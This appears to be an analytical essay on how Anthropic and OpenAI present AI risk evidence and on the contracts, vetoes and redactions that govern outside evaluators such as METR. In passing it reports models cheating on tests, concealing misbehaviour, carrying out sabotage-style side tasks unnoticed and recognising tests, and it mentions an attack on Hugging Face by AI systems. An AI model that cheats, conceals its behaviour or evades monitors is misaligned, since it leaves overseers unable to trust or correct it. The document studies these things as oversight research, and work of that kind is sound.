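The answer options had already removed a lot of information, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the idea absurd and someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box. "None of the participants" would still have been true if all 16 had seen a 45% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months, which would not be reassuring. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)",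 or letting people write any percentage.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That is quite plausible, because the question was complicated. But Anthropic checked only the more worrying answers. If three people misread the question in a way that made the model look too capable, and three others misread it in a way that made the model look too weak, following up only on the high answers would correct only the first error. This would happen even if everyone were honest and nobody felt any pressure.

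Employees may also feel pressured to give a safe answer in a direct conversation. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter tier of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and its opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" that tier. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but it thought this framing could lead them to understate what the model could do.

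Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it described the survey question in the report. Staff had considered what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding. Someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough might still expect larger ones to work, so the omission made the result sound a little stronger than it was.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them nearly one time in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). The sample wasn't random, so the actual chance could be higher or lower. METR also doubted surveys of this kind, because its own controlled trials had made it sceptical that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

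The risk report disclosed the 50% figure in its description of the survey, beside the result. Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.6 was harder to rule out than earlier models had been, and that the typical respondent felt 100% more productive with it. But the risk report did not disclose that five people had first answered differently, or that one had never given the answer attributed to everyone.

### METR's correction and its two reviews

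METR called the "none of the participants" sentence inaccurate. Its proposed replacement would have said that one participant "did not directly answer the question" and that the other fifteen, "after follow-up", thought there was a less than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

This version is longer and less comforting, but it includes what the original left out. The miscounted answer is the clearest error, but it affects only one person in 16. Restoring "less than 50%" to the result probably changes how a reader interprets it more than correcting the count does.

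METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, some of which did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion: METR's own tests of the model, and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

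METR also found a gap in the reasoning that better survey wording would not have fixed. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction.

METR compared the report's summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's monitoring with the private information it had received, and found them generally consistent.

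METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It sent two finished versions on 27 April and published both on 8 May. Anthropic had a veto but did not use it. The original version assesses the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assesses the report as METR expected it to read once Anthropic had corrected the survey result and restored the word "modest". METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue from the updated version and listed both in an appendix.

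METR advised readers to use the original review. That was sensible, because the original identifies a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, and the updated review finds none. Few readers would have learned that the mistake had ever been public if METR had published only the updated review, and publishing only the original would have been unfair to Anthropic once the company fixed the sentence. In March, METR (2026) had also published two reviews of the sabotage report, one of the 11 February version and another of a revised version it received on 3 March.

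It is unclear whether Anthropic made the survey correction. A copy of the risk report from 26 February has the original sentence, but it predates METR's complaint. In May, METR still expected the change and promised another review if the new text differed in a way that affected its opinions. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, shows no such review as of November. Either Anthropic made the correction as expected and METR had nothing to add, or Anthropic didn't make it. A dated changelog like the one in the system card would settle the question.

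### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August 2026 Anthropic was trying to estimate how much its models had sped up its research, and no longer asking whether they could replace a junior researcher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's new production code. The public version of that month's risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version, according to Brinsa, said it might be larger.

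METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also expresses more doubt than the public sentence does. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The number two matters because it is part of how Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy in force since July applies this term when Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from, say, more computing power.

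In the public sentence, Anthropic compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI, whereas the policy compares the present with the past. The two comparisons can give different results, because a company may also have hired more people or bought more chips since then. A drafter could in principle write accurately that AI had not doubled the speed of research even though the company was close to the policy's threshold or past it. A reader who knows only that the threshold involves a factor of two would probably take the sentence to mean that the company was safely below it.

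METR's figure of 1.97 can fairly be described as either "less than two" or "roughly two", but only "less than two" suggests that a threshold has not been crossed. The 1.5% difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure here. Brinsa reports that when METR later estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, its main analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

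The drafter could have chosen "not yet" in good faith, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. To use invented numbers, the drafter might have believed there was a 60% chance that the true figure was below two and a 40% chance that it was above. Asked for one short sentence, most people would report only the more likely side, leaving out the 40% chance, which would matter most to someone deciding whether to act on the threshold. Adding one word, as in "Probably not yet by a factor of 2", would have kept that information.

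Later documents used different wording. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speed-up at "at least 1.5" times, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. These figures may not measure the same thing as the August sentence. But "at least 1.5" and "not yet 2" could both describe a true value of 1.9, and a worried reader would interpret them very differently.

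In early November, in the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the policy threshold. Cotra thought it already had. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not worked on its assessment or seen the unredacted version. The filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to the threshold in August, but it doesn't prove that the August sentence was wrong, because three more months of progress may explain the change.

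### What summaries leave out

A summary can soften a carefully worded document by leaving out its caveats. In the body of the February risk report, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research in key fields. It also wrote that the model was still far from being able to automate all of the company's own AI research, but that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. The executive summary kept "far from" but left out that this was getting harder to demonstrate. It covered four types of risk in one table, and the limited space may explain the omission. But for an official who reads only that table, this caveat about the quality of the evidence may have been the most useful information.

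Drafters can also choose wording that is more cautious, and less favourable to the company, than their argument supports. Mowshowitz recounts that in the August report's section on models acting against their developers' intentions, Anthropic's argument led to a rating of "very low", but the company published "low" because it had become less certain. He found several of the supporting arguments weak but still agreed with the final rating.

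Anthropic also used the August report to correct the February one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider" these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating had been public for about six months. Rewording the February report could not have prevented the error, because the platforms were missing from the analysis itself.

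## Publication terms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can publish their disagreements with a company's wording, as METR did over Anthropic's staff survey. But they usually need information that only the company has, and they get it by signing a contract that limits what they may publish. METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, so it had to put its reviews of the February risk report through Anthropic's publication review.

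Few of these contracts are public. Outsiders know about them mostly from announcements and from short notes that evaluators add to their reports. METR's notes are especially useful because they cover several of its agreements over 15 months.

### What a contract settles

The contract first specifies what the evaluator will see. For example, OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't report how a problem developed during training.

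The confidentiality clause determines which findings the evaluator can publish without permission. Suppose an outside evaluator had produced the invented finding about the monitor. Anyone could repeat the basic test after the model's release, so the evaluator could probably publish the 23% figure freely. The 35% figure depends on the model's written reasoning, which the company supplied in confidence, so the evaluator would need the company's consent to publish it. A confidentiality clause can therefore let a company block particular conclusions even if the contract contains no explicit veto.

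The effect of a review also depends on who reads the draft and on what grounds they can cut it. A security engineer is well placed to recognise a trade secret, while communications staff are trained to notice what will look bad. If the contract lets the company remove "any non-public information", either has valid grounds to cut almost any new finding.

Contracts also differ in what happens if the company doesn't reply. The company can block a report by ignoring it if the evaluator needs approval, but if the evaluator only has to give notice, the report comes out on the planned date.

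Short deadlines further weaken an evaluator's position because they leave little time to dispute cuts to its report. METR, for example, first got access to OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its test results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

Finally, the contract may or may not let the evaluator disclose the contract's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls permission to do so a "meta-transparency" right and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Readers who don't know that a company could veto a report can't take that into account, and will probably assume that the evaluator was free to publish whatever it found.

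### METR's terms since August 2025

| Date | METR's work | Company's rights over the text | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Report on GPT-5 | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | No change to conclusions or tone |
| November 2025 | Report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Same as for GPT-5 | No change to conclusions or tone |
| May 2026 | Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Redaction and a general veto | Anthropic used neither |
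| May 2026 | Industry report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redaction and a silent exit, but no right of approval | Some supporting details removed, minor edits |
| June 2026 | Report on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff | No change to conclusions or tone |
| 15 October 2026 | Embedded team at Anthropic | Redaction in narrow categories, no veto | Announcement only |
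| 20 October 2026 | Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| 5 November 2026 | Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, and a review of the related section of the August report | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed from the assessment |

The companies in the industry report had no right to approve it, which METR described in May 2026 as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. OpenAI was one of those companies, but a month later METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol again required OpenAI's approval.

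METR said OpenAI required approval because it had shared sensitive information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the four companies in the industry report also shared sensitive information, including access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. OpenAI may have been more cautious about a report devoted to one of its own new models.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's embedded team. Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), over which Anthropic did have a veto. The reviewers had started work before the announcement and expected later projects to have different terms. Readers therefore can't infer a report's terms from a company's latest announcement and have to check the note on that report.

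### Approval by OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff

OpenAI describes outside teams' work on its models as open-ended testing in which they apply their own methods and reach their own assessment. The approval requirement applies when they want to publish.

In its note on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not for agreement with METR's conclusions about risk. METR reported making no changes to its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review, nor any other changes it considered problematic. It did not list the changes it made, so readers have to trust its judgement that they were harmless.

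METR also warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The contract thus gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding did. An informal understanding can work well between people who trust each other, and METR had reason to accept one, since it wanted to try out evaluation methods without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. But if METR had found something that could delay a launch, people who weren't part of the understanding might have decided whether to approve the report, and they could have relied on the contract.

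METR did not need OpenAI's approval to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. Once customers could use GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could publish the model's scores on programming tasks even if OpenAI objected. However, METR's conclusion that the model posed little risk also depended on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's answers to questions about its training. OpenAI had the most legal control over these parts of the report, which other researchers were also least able to check.

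METR included nearly the same note in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI approved that report even though parts of it were unflattering. METR wrote that it had detected cheating by the model at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI's approval of this finding is weak evidence of restraint, because METR could have published the rate anyway after the model's release. METR also wrote, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared, that the model had concealed misbehaviour. Approval of this second finding is better evidence, because OpenAI presumably could have blocked one that relied on its own incident records.

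### The silent exit

For its May 2026 industry report, METR accepted limits on what it could disclose publicly in return for more control over the text. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Until a company approved the release of any of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing.

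A company could apparently read METR's private report about it before deciding whether to stay. If the report was bad enough, the company could leave, and METR could not publish what it had learned in confidence. A company that stayed lost its right to leave silently once it approved the release of any information, and it never had a right to approve the final text.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, published the same month, had almost the opposite terms. Anthropic could veto the review, but METR could say publicly at any point in the process that it was working on one. If Anthropic had used its veto, METR could have announced the review and readers could have asked why it never appeared. Blocking the review would therefore have hurt Anthropic's reputation, whereas a company could have left the industry project silently without any damage to its own.

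There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave a first attempt silently. They were joining an untested process and giving METR unusual access to their internal models, and some might have refused to take part if leaving would have caused a scandal. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies made it less ready to contest cuts and influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also left out some weak but unflattering claims and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR noted a cut in the report only when it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions, so a number of interesting supporting details that the companies removed have no specific note.

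METR stood by its conclusions. The missing comparisons are probably a bigger loss to readers than the weak claims, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the worst safeguards. METR had information that might have helped answer that question, but it had a good reason not to try, since a company that expects to come last in a ranking is unlikely to take part.

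### Anthropic's embedded team

The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 gave METR a stronger position than it had in the earlier projects. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the main terms are that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

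Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its models' architectures. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Under these terms, Anthropic would find it harder to cut the 35% figure from the invented monitor report. The figure is non-public, but it isn't customer data, legal advice or a description of the model's architecture, so Anthropic would have to show that it fell into another category on the agreed list. Anthropic could remove the figure if the contract instead let it cut "any non-public information".

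That broader rule applied to METR's two November documents. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment of its research, and the METR review published the same day had the same condition. It is unclear how this fits with the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. The assessment's terms may predate the announcement, as the October review's terms did. Outsiders can't tell how narrow the categories are in practice until METR's embedded team publishes reports under the new terms.

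In its October update, Anthropic named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators in addition to METR, and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but says that no standards exist yet for how they should report what they find. Anthropic's promise not to veto publication was about METR's work and may not cover reports from Accenture or SecureBio.

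Accenture's financial relationship with Anthropic differs from METR's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In September Anthropic said it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. A month later Anthropic listed independence among its criteria for evaluators and said they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers responsible for this contract might still worry about its renewal.

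### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The individual agreements differ:

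| Assessor | Subject | Known publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI's general rules |
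| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish that fact and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

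This rule has some merit, because people make mistakes in casual conversation and formal confirmation makes the company responsible for the statement. But it also lets the company decide whether some testimony becomes public, and other restrictions make that testimony harder to get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore could not discreetly report a problem through Apollo.

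OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, was not satisfied. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

Transluce has published the most detailed account of its terms. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

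The right to report refusals is valuable because the final report usually doesn't show that an evaluator's brief was narrow. If Transluce asked for the records of a particular test and OpenAI refused, readers would at least learn that the records existed and that Transluce had asked for them.

Transluce first raises disputes about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it can compare the two versions and notice a misleading cut. It is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation, so it is not a substitute for an outside arbitrator.

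Goodfire's role is the furthest from public oversight. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer find faults during training could well make its models safer, but it gives the public little reason to trust that findings haven't been softened.

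Critics mostly compared these agreements with a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, calling this "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. Korbak knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, but he also had a personal dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

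The publication terms in the November agreements improve on the approval requirement that applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how redactions affect their conclusions. But OpenAI offers clearly less access than Anthropic gives METR. Narrow access could easily offset much of the benefit of the better publication terms, since assessors can only publish what they find.

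### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less information is available about other developers. Google and Meta accepted METR's terms for the May industry report, so both have taken part in at least one outside assessment without a right to approve the final text. They could also have withdrawn from it without public notice. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners in pilot assessments but does not give the publication terms for each one.

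xAI is not on METR's list, and no publication terms between xAI and an outside evaluator appear to be public. That doesn't prove that xAI has no outside evaluators or that it treats them badly. But if an evaluator does publish a favourable report on an xAI model, readers should first look for a note on who approved it.

### Proposals for a minimum standard

Evaluators and companies have each begun to publish rules for these arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare contracts without interpreting a differently worded footnote each time.

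Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and borrows many of them from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies don't give their findings much weight.

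Constantin reports that OpenAI published its own seven principles for assessors in September. Companies naturally state what they will accept, but such principles are closer to an opening offer than to an independent standard. Evaluators also have interests, since a standard that requires deep access and generous resources would help their work and bring them more of it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, questions whether evaluators should check companies' claims at all at this stage. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. She would prefer evaluators to investigate important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

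This disagreement affects which publication terms matter most. An evaluator who tests a precise claim can still tell the public something useful after heavy redaction, such as that the claim is false. But if Cotra is right that the evidence is the most valuable product, a company that redacts the evidence removes most of what outsiders need, even if it leaves the conclusion in. A good standard would have to limit redactions as well as ban vetoes.

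### Can an evaluator be a check if it depends on access?

Most of these agreements are voluntary, and a company can decline to sign another. Critics therefore doubt that an evaluator can be a real check on a company whose permission it needs. A reader commenting on METR's industry report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR's account supports part of this objection, since METR admits that its need for good relationships affected which cuts it contested. Even an honest evaluator may reasonably give up one sentence to keep its access for another year, but if it does this often enough, its reports will become milder.

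METR has also disclaimed the role of auditor, which critics say it can't fill. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its notes on the later OpenAI models contain similar warnings. METR deserves credit for this, but journalists and officials may still treat its reports as audits, and companies benefit when they do.

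METR refuses payment from AI companies, so it does not lose income when it criticises one. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Refusing payment removes an important conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on companies for access. METR says that companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which they measure use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that lost these could still pay its staff, but it would have much less to study.

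Cotra instead replies that if evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge their work, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. She gives the example of METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not the prompts it had used, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

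This is a good answer when the evidence is public. It is much weaker for METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because the company cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can't easily evaluate METR and have to rely on its reputation.

METR's record also counts in its favour. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate while Anthropic held a veto, and Anthropic let it publish, which suggests that METR was not timid and that Anthropic was not determined to suppress criticism. But METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similarly reassuring. We therefore can't tell from either case what a company would do with a report that called its model too dangerous to use. A successful veto might also never become public, so the published reports are bound to make companies look somewhat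 more tolerant than they are.

Companies have recently made it harder for themselves to refuse evaluators. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly named their evaluators. If METR's team left Anthropic next month, reporters would ask why, and METR would be in a stronger position than it was during the industry pilot.

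METR has found mistakes in companies' arguments and told the public about them, which is more than most outsiders can do, but it can't demand a document or stop a launch. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners in large banks. However, METR is at Anthropic by agreement and lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have.

Changing who pays would not fix this, because even an evaluator that doesn't need a company's money can't test an unreleased model if the company can refuse. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

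## Redactions and how to judge them

Companies have usually kept a right to redact, even where they have given up a veto. Readers depend on someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions to tell them whether a company uses this right well. METR has filled this role for several of Anthropic's risk reports, and in November 2026 it had to explain much larger cuts to a report of its own.

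### METR's four tests

In 2025 Anthropic wrote its pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It gave METR the complete text alongside the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much of it.
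- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons that the company gave publicly.
- Balance: whether the cuts are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the missing information matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic apparently proposed these criteria or at least agreed to them, which would make it awkward for the company to dismiss a bad result.

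A cut can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose the developer in the invented monitor case removes the 35% figure to protect its method of reading the model's reasoning. The scope is tiny, since only one number is missing. But the justification is weak, because a rival couldn't reconstruct the method from a percentage. Publishing the figure and withholding the description of the method would be a fair balance. The figure is also material, so removing it would do a lot of damage.

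METR's materiality test defines "material" more narrowly than the word's ordinary meaning. Read literally, the test covers only information that bears on METR's disagreements with the company, so it would leave out a secret fact that persuaded METR to agree, which readers would also want to know. In practice METR applied the test more broadly, as its treatment of the pilot report shows.

### A justified cut that was also material

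Anthropic's cuts to the pilot report were fairly small. They covered details of how it filters training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, which gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR also accepted Anthropic's reasons for the cuts, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information.

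However, some of the redacted details mattered because Anthropic had used them to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR also relied on redacted information when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.1 was low.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differ, and an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4. (Effective compute measures how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms.) METR thought it appropriate to keep the estimate itself secret.

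This was a modest gain, since readers learned what kind of evidence existed but not how large the increase was. Still, they could now see which of METR's conclusions they had to take on trust. METR could ask for the summary because it saw the planned cuts before publication.

### The five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report

METR used the same tests in March 2026 for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages and given a reason for each in a footnote:

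| Number of cuts | Anthropic's label | METR's view of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Intellectual property | Accurate |
| One | Intellectual property | The passage contains none, but it is commercially sensitive |
| One | Public safety | "Public safety and operational security" would be better |

METR described all four intellectual property labels as appropriate, which was generous because one of them covered no intellectual property. Intellectual property is a fairly definite category that includes trade secrets and inventions, whereas commercially sensitive information is almost anything that might cost a company money, which can include an embarrassing test result. METR did not suggest that this passage was embarrassing, but a reader who saw only the label could not have known that the company was using it loosely.

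The public safety label has a similar problem. Operational security normally means protecting an organisation's defences and routines from people who might get around them. This can be a good reason to cut a passage, and it may protect the public too, but it also serves the company's interests, which "public safety" doesn't convey.

On balance, METR sided with Anthropic on the redactions, except for part of one passage. It wrote that the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions, and it tried to mark where secret information had affected its opinions.

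Readers have to trust METR on this. They have some reason to, because in the same review METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning at length, including its heavy reliance on artificial tests that the model might recognise as tests.

### Evidence that was never in the text

METR's tests apply to passages that a company wrote and then removed, not to evidence that the company never put in the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published each answer.

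Some of these answers changed METR's opinion. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this, and so less dangerous, than the public text suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained uncaught errors.

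Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. In another private answer, Anthropic gave METR information about changes in scale and training between the two models. Partly because of this, METR thought the changes might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour offered little reassurance about Opus 4.6. METR rated this a minor issue, but readers can't check that rating because they don't know what the changes were.

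A report with no redactions can still withhold a lot of evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

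The number of redactions is a poor measure of secrecy. A company that writes a detailed draft and marks five redactions may tell readers more than one that writes a vague draft and redacts nothing. If critics judged companies by the number of redactions, they would encourage vague drafts.

A short list of what was removed often helps more, and it need not reveal the redacted material. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its report on GPT-5: details and exact wording of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions. Researchers who study how models reason now know that longer extracts exist, and they can ask for them.

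### The assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

The cuts to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research were far larger. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

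Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story on Scripps News, summarizes the finding in one sentence as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning the kind of task or the uncertainty.

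The most detailed evidence left in the public version is an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate came from this index. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

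One of the main benefits of publishing these numbers is that readers can dispute them, but readers can't dispute most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and its notes in the text covered every cut that was important to its conclusions, but that some cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing their contents. METR also promised to describe every important cut in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which it published the same day.

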